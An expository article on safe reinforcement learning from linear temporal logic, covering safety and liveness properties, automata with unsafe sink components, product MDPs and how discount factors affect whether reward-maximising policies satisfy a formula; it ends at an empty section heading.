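# Unsafe sink components as safety signals in reinforcement learning from temporal logic

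## Reinforcement learning with a safety rule and a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment. It usually learns from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Many tasks have both a goal and a safety rule. For example, a delivery robot should reach its charging station and never fall down the stairs, either on the way or afterwards. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for specifying how systems should behave over time, can express both requirements in one formula. Software can translate the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks the robot's run step by step. If the robot breaks the safety rule, the automaton enters an unsafe sink component, a group of states that it cannot leave and in which it can never accept the run. Several training methods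 use entry into this component as a signal of failure.

### Decision processes and policies

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know these probabilities at first. At each time step it observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward.

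A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. The return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return; with γ = 0.99, it adds about 0.90. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. To find one, it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, instead of repeating those that have given the highest rewards so far. Exploration can be dangerous because the agent may discover a hazard, such as a pit, only by falling into it.

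### Labels, "always" and "eventually"

A safety rule or a goal concerns the whole run, which labels describe without irrelevant detail. A designer picks some atomic propositions, which are statements such as "safe" or "goal" that are true or false in each state. The label of a state is the set of propositions that are true there. An infinite run through the states gives an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is true or false of that sequence.

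*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) builds formulas from atomic propositions using "not", "and", and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. The other two operators needed here are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true until φ" and holds if φ is true at some step. G φ ("always φ") is short for "not eventually not φ" and holds if φ is true at every step.

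The task of the delivery robot is then

G safe ∧ F goal

which in words is: "safe" holds at every step of the run, and "goal" holds at one step at least. The robot may leave the goal again, but it may never be unsafe, not even long after reaching the goal. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a formula of the same shape, G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), for an agent in a grid world with bombs and coloured goal cells.

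### What a finite run can settle

If any label in the first k steps of a run lacks "safe", the formula G safe is false for that run, and nothing the robot does later can change that. A finite sequence of labels is a bad prefix if no continuation of it satisfies the formula. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same definition. G safe is a safety property because the first unsafe step completes a bad prefix.

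G safe is an invariant, the simplest kind of safety property, which puts the same condition on the current label at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. They contrast this with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. This is also a safety property, but checking it requires remembering when the valve opened.

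Unlike G safe, F goal cannot be refuted by a finite run, because however long the robot has wandered, it might reach the goal at the next step. F goal is therefore a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness informally, as "something bad does not happen" and "something good eventually happens", and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction precise. They also proved that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a different, machine-checked proof of this theorem in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. The formula G safe ∧ F goal already has this form, with G safe as the safety property and F goal as the liveness property.

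Amjad and colleagues use a version of LTL that returns one of three verdicts on a finite prefix: true, false, or undecided. The verdict on G safe starts as undecided and can only change to false, while the verdict on F goal can only change to true. The verdict on their conjunction can only change to false, because a robot that has reached its goal can still break the safety rule later. A safety breach can therefore become certain at a definite moment in a training run, but success of the whole formula never can, which is a good part of the appeal of using a breach as a training signal.

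The definition of a bad prefix covers all label sequences, including those the environment cannot produce. A robot locked in a harmless room will never reach its goal, but its labels so far are not a bad prefix, because the definition allows a "goal" label to follow. The classification also depends on runs being infinite. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is a safety property, because 100 steps without reaching the goal violate it. Ansarifard and colleagues use a variant of LTL for finite runs, in which F goal is false if the run ends before reaching the goal.

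### Safe always, or safe until the goal

The reach-avoid formula, safe U goal, is closely related to the formula above. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) defines it as ¬Avoid U Goal and makes the Avoid and Goal states absorbing, so a run that enters one never leaves. The formula requires the robot to reach the goal and to be safe at every step before that, but it requires nothing afterwards.

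Suppose the robot crosses a corridor, reaches the charging station at the third step, idles there for one step and then rolls down the stairs. Its labels are {safe}, {safe}, {safe, goal}, {safe, goal}, and then the empty set. This run satisfies the reach-avoid formula safe U goal but violates G safe ∧ F goal. The same is true of a run that stays safe until it reaches a charging station in an unsafe spot, because "until" does not require "safe" at the step where "goal" becomes true. Any run that satisfies G safe ∧ F goal also satisfies safe U goal, so a policy's probability of satisfying the conjunction is never higher than its probability of satisfying the reach-avoid formula.

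A stricter safety rule is not necessarily better. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an autonomous car that must not enter an intersection before it reaches a position where conflicting traffic can see it. Once there, the car is supposed to drive into the intersection, which an "always" rule would forbid. For stairs and pits, most designers would mean "always".

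The difference disappears if the run stops at the goal. Ansarifard and colleagues rewrite their formula as (¬bomb) U goal because the goal is not a bomb and reaching it ends the episode. Papers also use the term "reach-avoid" differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) uses it for always avoiding the bad states and reaching the goal with probability one, while *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses it for reaching a target set before an avoid set within a fixed time. Below, "the reach-avoid formula" means safe U goal.

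### A robot with two routes

In a random environment, a policy produces a probability distribution over runs. Two probabilities, which need not add up to 1, summarise this distribution. The satisfaction probability is the chance that a run satisfies the whole formula. The violation probability is the chance that a run ever breaks G safe, which in the automaton means entering the unsafe sink component.

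For example, a robot stands at a start position with three options. The short route takes one step and ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in a pit with probability 0.1. The long route takes ten steps and always reaches the goal. The robot can also wait at the start. "Safe" is true everywhere except in the pit, and "goal" is true only at the goal. The robot can stay at the goal forever, and we assume it does.

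On the short route, nine runs in ten produce the labels {safe}, {safe, goal}, {safe, goal} and so on, which satisfy the formula. In the remaining runs, the second label lacks "safe", so the first two labels already form a bad prefix. A robot that waits forever produces {safe} at every step. It never breaks the safety rule but never reaches the goal, and an observer can never prove from the labels seen so far that it has failed.

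| Policy at the start | Satisfaction probability | Violation probability | Safe forever, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting at the start changes neither the probability of satisfying the formula nor the probability of violating it, as long as the robot eventually leaves. Suppose that at each step there, the robot takes the short route with probability p, takes the long route with probability q, and otherwise waits. If p + q is above zero, it will eventually leave, and it satisfies the formula with probability (0.9p + q)/(p + q) and violates it with probability 0.1p/(p + q). The formula sets no deadline, whereas a discounted return penalises delay.

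The outcome in the last column of the table does occur in experiments. Ansarifard and colleagues trained sequence models on recorded runs in their grid world, with an extra term in the training loss that favours satisfying the formula. At a weight of 0.6 on that term, one of their two model types, the Decision Transformer, stopped hitting bombs entirely but also never reached a goal, so counting violations alone would give it a perfect score. It needed a weight of 0.8 to both avoid bombs and reach a goal. The other type, the Trajectory Transformer, satisfied the formula in 4.7% of runs at its best setting and hit a bomb in 65.0%, which leaves about 30% that did neither.

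For the robot with two routes, the long route has both the highest satisfaction probability and the lowest violation probability. If that route is blocked, no option is best on both measures. The short route has the highest satisfaction probability, 0.9, but only waiting forever reduces the violation probability to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues encountered this kind of conflict in a case study and found that maximising the probability of one combined formula can significantly lower the probability of staying safe. Their algorithm therefore maximises the probability of safety first, then that of the remaining LTL task, and finally the discounted reward. In the blocked example, this ranking makes the robot wait forever, which is safe but never reaches the goal. The logic does not determine how much risk the goal is worth, so someone has to decide.

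### Safe at the end or safe throughout

If a robot always takes the long route after training, its violation probability is 0, even if it fell into the pit many times while learning. Discussions of safe reinforcement learning often conflate a safe final policy, few violations during training, and no violations during training.

The first aim concerns only the final policy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for constraints that must hold at every step, call this safety "after convergence". Methods with this aim typically use soft penalties to discourage violations and do not restrict exploration, so learning is efficient but intermediate policies may be unsafe. For safety during training, Zhao and colleagues require every intermediate policy to meet the constraints. This takes either substantial prior knowledge of the environment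 or cautious expansion from an initial policy known to be safe, and in both cases the agent explores less. Alshiekh and colleagues adopt the stricter aim, defining safe reinforcement learning to cover both the learning and execution phases. Goodall and Belardinelli describe it more loosely as safe behaviour "at deployment and possibly during training as well". The term "safe reinforcement learning" can therefore refer to either aim.

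The middle aim, few violations, can be supported by a proof or by measurements. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound for an algorithm whose policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, the total violation stays below a limit that depends on the length of this phase and not on the length of training, and the later policies and the final one are all safe. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which violations during training stayed below 0.4% in one setting of its method and at zero in another, while a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty weight as it learns, violated the constraints significantly. Observing no violations in an experiment is encouraging but does not prove that none can occur.

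The definition of a violation also matters. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises return while keeping an expected cost below a limit, so a policy can stay within the limit and still produce unsafe runs. If the limit is 0.1 falls per episode, the short route is allowed, and a thousand episodes of it will lead to about a hundred falls.

If the robot trains for 1,000 episodes and tries the short route in a tenth of them, it will fall about ten times during training, even if it ends up always preferring the long route. Ten falls do little harm in a simulator, but a single fall may wreck a physical robot. *SPoRt* (2025) criticises standard policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher return, for letting the agent explore any behaviour during training, including unsafe behaviour. It adds that a safety guarantee for one policy does not necessarily hold once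 the policy changes, and training changes it constantly.

The robot also cannot measure the risk of the short route by experience without taking that risk. The chance of at least one fall is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. If the robot must never fall, it has to learn that the short route is dangerous from something other than its own trials. Alshiekh and colleagues draw this conclusion for exploration in general. They propose a shield, a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions using an abstract model of the environment supplied in advance.

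## How the formula becomes an automaton with an unsafe sink

A training method needs a program that detects and records violations, whether the goal is a safe final policy or safety during training. For an LTL task, this program is an automaton. It reads the labels of a run one at a time and stores only the information about the past that matters for the formula.

### Three states for "always safe and eventually goal"

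An automaton has a finite set of states, an initial state, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of current state and label. For G safe ∧ F goal, three states are enough, because only two facts about the past matter: whether the robot has ever been unsafe and, if not, whether it has reached the goal. Call the states "waiting", "goal seen" and "violated". The propositions "safe" and "goal" allow four different labels, so the transition function has twelve entries:

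| Current state | {safe} | {safe, goal} | {goal} | { } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (initial) | waiting | goal seen | violated | violated |
| Goal seen (accepting) | goal seen | goal seen | violated | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The label {goal} leads to "violated" because it describes a goal in an unsafe place, such as a charging station at the foot of the stairs. The automaton for the reach-avoid formula safe U goal has the same three states, and only three transitions differ. In that automaton, {goal} leads from "waiting" to "goal seen", and no label leads out of "goal seen".

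The next table follows two robots through the automaton for G safe ∧ F goal. One takes the short route, reaches the goal and stays there. The other reaches its charging station at the third step and later rolls down the stairs. By the sixth step, someone has carried it back to the corridor.

| Step | Label, short route | State afterwards | Label, robot that falls | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
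| 1 | {safe} | waiting | {safe} | waiting |
| 2 | {safe, goal} | goal seen | {safe} | waiting |
| 3 | {safe, goal} | goal seen | {safe, goal} | goal seen |
| 4 | {safe, goal} | goal seen | {safe, goal} | goal seen |
| 5 | {safe, goal} | goal seen | { } | violated |
| 6 | {safe, goal} | goal seen | {safe} | violated |

At step 6 the second robot is safe again and has the same label as at step 1, but the automaton remains in "violated". A program that used only the current label would have no record of the fall.

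### Accepting an infinite run

An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects a sequence by the state it ends in. An infinite run has no last state, so these automata use Büchi acceptance, which means they accept a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. "Goal seen" is the only accepting state here. The robot on the short route is in that state at every step from the second onwards, so the automaton accepts its run. The robot that falls visits "goal seen" only twice, and a robot that waits forever never visits it. The automaton rejects both runs, although only the robot that falls reaches "violated".

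Some tasks need several accepting sets. In a generalised Büchi automaton with accepting sets F₁, …, F_f, an accepted run must visit each set infinitely often. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) use such an automaton for a robot that must forever alternate between photographing a target and uploading the pictures to a user.

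The three-state automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The standard counterexample is F G y, "eventually y holds forever". Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) illustrate it in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* with an agent that should reach a yellow zone and stay there. Their automaton starts in state 0 and stays there until the agent takes an ε-transition, which moves the automaton to the accepting state 1 without reading a label. The transition is the agent's guess that it has entered the yellow zone for good. After that, the first label without y sends the automaton to state 2, which is a sink.

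An automaton of this kind is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). Its states fall into two groups, an initial part Q_N and an accepting part Q_D, which satisfy three conditions:

- From every state in Q_D, each label leads to exactly one next state, which is also in Q_D.
- Q_D has no ε-transitions of its own, so guesses occur only in Q_N or on the way from Q_N to Q_D.
- All accepting states are in Q_D.

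The automaton for G safe ∧ F goal needs no guesses, and all three of its states can go into Q_D.

The restriction on guessing matters because the agent must act before it knows the future. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) point out in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that policy synthesis is generally not meaningful over an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, and that not even every LDBA construction is suitable for computing probabilities. The older alternative is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a more complicated acceptance condition and whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For the photographing robot, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues report 11 states for the Rabin automaton and 5 for the LDBA.

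### Getting the automaton from a translator

Designers rarely work out large automata by hand. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) refers readers to Owl, a library that converts LTL formulas into LDBAs. Rabinizer, a related tool, translates LTL into several kinds of automata, including LDBAs. In *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022), a Python tool for reinforcement learning from LTL, the user enters the automaton as a short function that takes a label and returns the next state. The tool reserves −1 for the non-accepting sink.

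The translated automaton may not contain an explicit sink, because automata theory allows a state to have no transition for some label. A run that meets such a label ends there and counts as rejected. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues give an example with the arcade game Pacman, where the player must eat two pieces of food in either order and never touch a ghost. The automaton has to distinguish four situations in which success is still possible: nothing eaten, only the first piece eaten, only the second, and both. They report an LDBA with four states, so none of them can be a sink. To use a sink as a signal, one has to add it and direct all the missing transitions to it. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) avoids this problem by requiring every state to have a successor for every label.

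### Combining the automaton with the environment

The automaton knows only labels, and the environment's state does not record whether the robot has already reached the goal or broken the rule. The product MDP combines them. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. If L(s′) denotes the label of s′, its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

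The environment still moves at random, and the automaton follows without adding any randomness. For each ε-transition in the automaton, the agent gets an extra action that changes q with probability 1 and leaves s unchanged.

In the example with two routes, the robot begins in the pair (start, waiting). The short route leads to (goal, goal seen) with probability 0.9 and to (pit, violated) with probability 0.1. The pair (pit, waiting) has probability 0 because the pit's label lacks "safe". The environment has twelve states: the start, the pit, the goal and nine cells along the long route. Combining them with the three automaton states gives 36 pairs, of which the robot can reach only twelve.

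More pairs become reachable if the robot can drive back from the goal into the corridor. The same corridor cell can then be paired with "waiting" or "goal seen", and a policy on the product can choose a different action for each pair. Before reaching the goal, the robot should head for the charging station, and afterwards it only needs to avoid the stairs. A policy that depends only on the current pair therefore corresponds to a policy with a small, finite memory in the original environment.

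The product also lets us express both probabilities from the previous section in terms of visits to states. The violation probability is the chance of ever reaching a pair whose automaton state is "violated", and the satisfaction probability is the chance of visiting pairs with "goal seen" infinitely often.

A learning program never has to build the product. It stores the current automaton state and updates it after each action:

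1. The agent observes the pair (s, q) and chooses an action a.
2. The environment returns its next state s′.
3. A labelling function returns L(s′), for example {safe}.
4. The program looks up q′ = δ(q, L(s′)) in the transition table.
5. The agent learns from the step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) and continues from there.

This loop doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it works in an unknown environment. It also works for robots with continuous positions and speeds, where Cai and Vasile note that the product can't be written out explicitly. They do assume that the robot observes its state and the correct label at every step.

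Papers differ on which label the automaton reads. In the formula above, as in the work of Hasanbeig and co-authors, it reads the label of the state that the robot enters. Bozkurt and colleagues and Cai and Vasile use the label of the state that the robot leaves, so the automaton registers a fall into the pit one step later. The delay makes no difference to an infinite run, but if a program stops the episode as soon as the robot falls, the automaton may never read the label of the pit and so never enter "violated". Under the convention used above, the automaton does not read the label of the start state when the robot first moves, so the program has to read that label separately before the first action.

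### Finding the sink component

In a three-state automaton anyone can see which state is the trap. For larger automata, a program can find it from the graph. Draw an arrow from one state to another if some label or ε-transition leads there. A set of states is strongly connected if each of its states can reach every other one along the arrows, and a strongly connected component is a set of this kind that no larger one contains. The procedure has three steps:

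1. Compute all strongly connected components. Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method, does this in time proportional to the number of states and arrows.
2. Keep the components that no arrow leaves.
3. Discard every remaining component that contains at least one state from each accepting set. A run inside such a component can cycle through all the accepting sets forever, so acceptance is still possible.

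The remaining components are the non-accepting sink components. In the automaton for G safe ∧ F goal, each state forms its own component. Arrows lead from "waiting" to both other states and from "goal seen" to "violated". Only "violated" has no exit, and it is not accepting, so it is the only non-accepting sink component. These components can be computed from the automaton alone, once, before training begins.

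### A missing condition in the definition

Much of this literature uses a definition that leaves out the second step of the procedure. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues call a set of automaton states a non-accepting sink component if it is strongly connected, does not include all the accepting sets, and is not part of a larger strongly connected set. The same definition appears in Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues' *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) and in a 2020 paper by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, which combines an LTL task with a "safe padding" that restricts exploration.

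Read literally, these conditions also fit the harmless state "waiting". It is strongly connected because the label {safe} leads from it back to itself. It is not accepting, and no larger strongly connected set contains it, because the automaton cannot return to "waiting" from either of the other states. Yet the robot can still reach the goal from there. The 2019 learning algorithm by Hasanbeig and colleagues continues an episode only while the automaton is outside the sinks, so if "waiting" were listed as a sink, every episode would end before the robot's first action.

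The three written conditions cannot be the intended definition. In their 2020 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues remark that once the automaton has entered a sink, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero under any policy, which is false of "waiting". Yuan and colleagues describe the sinks as "surely non-accepting and impossible to escape from". The intended set was evidently right, but the written definition omits a condition, so a programmer who implements it will get the wrong set.

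Cai and Vasile add the missing requirement by defining a non-accepting sink component as a strongly connected graph "with no outgoing transitions." They also require that no run starting in one of its states can satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition. Such a component is maximal because a set without exits cannot be part of a larger strongly connected set.

Their wording also removes an ambiguity about acceptance. A component that "does not include all accepting sets" could miss some accepting set entirely or contain only part of it. In the *LCRL* paper's example automaton, the task is to stay at one of two goals forever, and the single accepting set consists of states 1 and 2, one for each goal. Neither state can reach the other, so the component {1} contains only half of the accepting set, yet a run that stays in state 1 forever is still accepted. The correct test is therefore whether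 the component shares at least one state with every accepting set.

| | Hasanbeig and co-authors, 2019 and 2020 | Cai and Vasile |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly connected | required | required |
| No exit | intended but not written | required |
| Maximal | required | follows from having no exit |
| Acceptance | does not include all accepting sets | impossible from every state in the set |
| "Waiting" counts as a sink | yes, if read literally | no |
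| "Violated" counts as a sink | yes | yes |

Cai and Vasile then single out the sinks that mark a safety violation. They consider tasks of the form G φ_safe ∧ φ_g, where φ_safe is a condition on the current state and φ_g is any other LTL formula. The unsafe states are the sink states that the automaton enters from every state when it reads a label that violates φ_safe. In the three-state automaton, the labels { } and {goal} lead to "violated" from every state, so "violated" is the unsafe sink. In the product, the unsafe sink component consists of all pairs (s, q) in which q is an unsafe state. Cai and Vasile propose it as an "indicator of unsafety" during learning.

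Their definition applies to invariants. Other safety properties need a different test. One example is the requirement that the valve stay open for at least three seconds. With one step per second, its automaton has the states "closed", "open for one second", "open for two seconds", "open for three seconds or more" and "violated". Closing the valve after one or two seconds leads to "violated", but closing it after three leads back to "closed". No label is unsafe in every state, so the program could not recognise a violation from the current label alone, but the automaton records it by entering the sink.

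### A time-out is not a violation

The goal adds no non-accepting sink. An automaton for F goal alone needs two states, "waiting" and "goal seen". The goal's label moves the automaton from "waiting" to "goal seen", where it stays whatever labels follow. "Waiting" is not a sink because it has an exit. "Goal seen" is a sink, but the procedure discards it because it is accepting.

A robot may therefore wander through the corridor for hours, and the automaton will still be in the state it started in. But training episodes have to end. *LCRL* stops them after 4,000 steps by default, and the 2019 algorithm by Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues ends an episode when the automaton enters a sink or the episode reaches a step limit. A program that records only that an episode ended can't tell a slow robot from a fallen one, so it also has to check which state the automaton was in when the episode ended.

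The result changes if the time limit is part of the task, as in "reach the goal within 100 steps". The automaton then has to count steps, and it enters a non-accepting sink if the robot doesn't reach the goal in time, even though nothing dangerous has happened.

Requiring several goals in sequence does not necessarily add a sink either. In Cai and Vasile's example, a robot has to visit ten regions in order while avoiding unsafe ones. The formula nests "eventually" operators, so the robot must eventually reach the first region, after that eventually reach the second, and so on. The automaton has one sink and eleven states that record progress. A robot that passes through the fifth region too early can come back later, so only the unsafe regions lead to the sink.

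*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) likewise notes that its sequential tasks have no natural sink. Its exploration method needs one, because without any chance of failure all automaton states would have the same value and the agent would get no guidance. The method therefore adds a virtual sink, which corresponds to no event in the environment, and assumes that the automaton can enter it from any state. This assumption loses its influence as training progresses.

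Even without a sink, the robot can fail. Once the policy is fixed, the product becomes a Markov chain, a random process without choices, which can have its own traps. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such a trap a rejecting bottom strongly connected component. Under the policy that waits forever, the pair (start, waiting) is one, since the robot never leaves it and the automaton never accepts. A locked room has the same effect under every policy. The automaton cannot detect either case because it contains no information about policies or walls. For the same reason, it remains in "waiting" while a robot slides towards the stairs, in a doomed state from which no action is certain to save it.

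### Sinks that mark failure without danger

Some tasks can fail permanently without putting anyone at risk. For example, if a robot with the ordering task ¬b U a ("not b until a") visits b before a, no later action can satisfy the formula, and the automaton enters a non-accepting sink. The photographing robot's task contains a similar clause, which forbids the robot from visiting the user until it has taken a picture of the target. It also contains the clause G ¬obs ("never hit an obstacle"). Arriving at the user without a picture is a nuisance, while hitting an obstacle may damage the robot, but either event makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

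The two kinds of failure can share a single sink. For the task G safe ∧ (¬b U a), the smallest complete automaton has three states: "waiting for a", "a seen" and one sink. It enters the sink from "waiting for a" if the robot visits b before a, and from either non-sink state if the robot is unsafe. Separate sinks are unnecessary because the formula can no longer be satisfied after either failure.

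This is a problem for Cai and Vasile's indicator. The shared sink meets their definition of an unsafe state because every automaton state moves to it on an unsafe label, but the robot can also enter it by visiting b in a safe room. The indicator is exact for G safe ∧ F goal, because F goal cannot fail at any finite step, but it can give false alarms when φ_g contains an ordering clause or a deadline. A false alarm is harmful if the program responds to it as it would to a fall.

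Wrong guesses have the same effect. The *LCRL* automaton for staying at one of two goals forever while avoiding unsafe cells enters state −1 if the robot steps on an unsafe cell. It also does so if the agent has guessed that it will stay at the first goal and then moves to a harmless cell beside it. Counting visits to −1 as accidents would therefore overstate the danger, especially early in training, when the agent still guesses badly.

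Other formalisms include this broader meaning in the definition. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses automata with a single rejecting state that the automaton cannot leave once it enters. Reaching this state means the agent can no longer achieve the goal, whatever the reason.

A program can isolate breaches of safety in two simple ways. The first is to check the label when the automaton enters the sink. If the label lacks "safe", the robot has broken the safety rule. This test misses a robot that visits b too early and then falls down the stairs, because the automaton is already in the sink when the fall occurs. The second, more reliable way is to run two automata side by side, as Bozkurt and colleagues do. One tracks only the safety rule and the other tracks the rest of the task, so a state of the product consists of an environment state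 and two automaton states. Their safety automaton is deterministic, and all its non-accepting states are absorbing. It enters one of them if and only if the robot has broken the safety rule, whatever has happened to the rest of the task. Running two automata makes the product somewhat larger.

### The sink and bad prefixes

A safety automaton of this kind is closely related to an automaton for bad prefixes. For G safe, both can use the same two-state diagram. The automaton stays in "safe so far" until it reads a label without "safe", then moves to "violated" and stays there. If it is an ordinary finite automaton and "violated" is its only final state, it accepts exactly the bad prefixes of G safe. If it takes infinite runs as input and "safe so far" is the accepting state, it is the safety automaton.

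The formula G safe ∧ F goal has the same bad prefixes as G safe, because any finite sequence in which every label contains "safe" can satisfy the formula by continuing with {safe, goal} forever. Merging "waiting" and "goal seen" in the three-state automaton therefore produces the two-state automaton. For this formula, a run enters the unsafe sink exactly when it completes a bad prefix.

In other deterministic automata, bad prefixes lead to states from which the automaton can no longer accept. Every non-accepting sink component consists of such states, but there may be others. Suppose a designer tracks G safe ∧ (¬b U a) with two automata side by side and then searches the combined graph for sinks. If the robot falls before it has visited either a or b, the combined state is "violated, waiting for a". Success is already impossible, but a later visit to a or b would still change the second part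 of the state. The state is therefore not a sink under Cai and Vasile's definition, and the signal would come late or not at all. A translator that merges equivalent states removes this problem. Otherwise, the program can mark every state with no path to a component that can accept.

With ε-transitions, a run can reach a sink without having produced a bad prefix. The formula F G y has no bad prefixes, because an agent that has left the yellow zone can return and stay there. But its LDBA has a sink, and an agent that takes the ε-transition too early ends up in it. The same labels could still have begun a satisfying run if the agent had taken the transition later.

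## Turning satisfaction of the formula into a reward

The automaton tracks whether a run can still satisfy the formula, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward after every step. The simplest approach gives the agent a positive reward in accepting states and zero everywhere else. The agent then receives no reward in the unsafe sink, so the only penalty for entering it is the loss of rewards it could have collected later. It is difficult to choose rewards and discounts so that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

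### Paying for accepting states

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses two discount factors, γ and γ_B. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Every other state, including the sink, gives a reward of 0 and multiplies all later rewards by γ.

Suppose the robot reaches the goal after T steps and stays safe forever. Its T steps in "waiting" pay nothing and reduce all later rewards by the factor γ^T. From then on every state is accepting, so the return is

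γ^T (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = γ^T,

because the series adds up to 1/(1 − γ_B). A successful run is therefore worth at most 1, and a run that never reaches the goal is worth 0.

For the robot with two routes, the expected return is 0.9γ on the short route and γ¹⁰ on the long route. With γ = 0.99, these are 0.891 and 0.904, so the robot learns to take the long route, which always satisfies the formula. With γ = 0.98, they are 0.882 and 0.817, so the robot learns to take the short route and falls into the pit one time in ten. The long route has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.988.

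Waiting forever and falling straight into the pit both have a return of 0. If the long route is blocked, the robot will take the short route, since 0.9γ is greater than 0. A designer who wants the robot to wait instead needs an extra signal, such as a penalty for entering the sink.

### When the violation comes late

In these examples the robot falls before it has received any reward. A robot that reaches the goal, stays in "goal seen" for n steps and then breaks the safety rule still gets a return of γ^T(1 − γ_B^n). With γ_B = 0.99 and n = 100, the run violates the formula but gets about 0.63 of the return of a fully successful run. The table gives this fraction for other values.

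| Accepting steps before the violation | γ_B = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.999 | γ_B = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.095 |

This can reverse the ranking of policies. For example, a robot might choose between two charging stations, each one step from the start. It always reaches the one on a ramp, but then keeps sliding a little and rolls off after 100 steps. The other is on level ground, where the robot would be safe forever, but it gets there with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls into a pit. Choosing the ramp satisfies the formula with probability 0, and choosing the level station satisfies it with probability 0.6. But with γ_B = 0.99, the ramp has the higher return, 0.63γ against 0.6γ. The level station has the higher return only when γ_B exceeds about 0.991.

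A small constant risk has a similar effect. If a robot at the goal has a chance p of falling at every step, its value there is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B(1 − p)). For p = 0.001 and γ_B = 0.99, this is 0.91, but the satisfaction probability is 0 because the robot eventually falls with probability 1. A per-step risk well below 1 − γ_B hardly affects the return.

Raising both discount factors towards 1 solves the problem in the limit. For G safe ∧ F goal it is enough that both approach 1, because a robot that has reached the goal is in an accepting state at every step until it breaks the rule. Tasks that require repeated visits to a goal need a further condition. If a patrolling robot is in an accepting state at every second step, its value is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γγ_B). With both factors at 0.99 this is only about 0.50, and it stays near one half however close to 1 they are, as long as they are equal. With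 γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99 it is 0.99. The condition is therefore that γ_B approaches 1 and that 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

Under this condition, the return of every fixed policy on a finite product approaches its satisfaction probability. A finite product has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each pair, and at least one of them is optimal. So beyond some threshold the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. The threshold depends on the environment, which the agent does not know.

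### Earlier rewards that select the wrong policy

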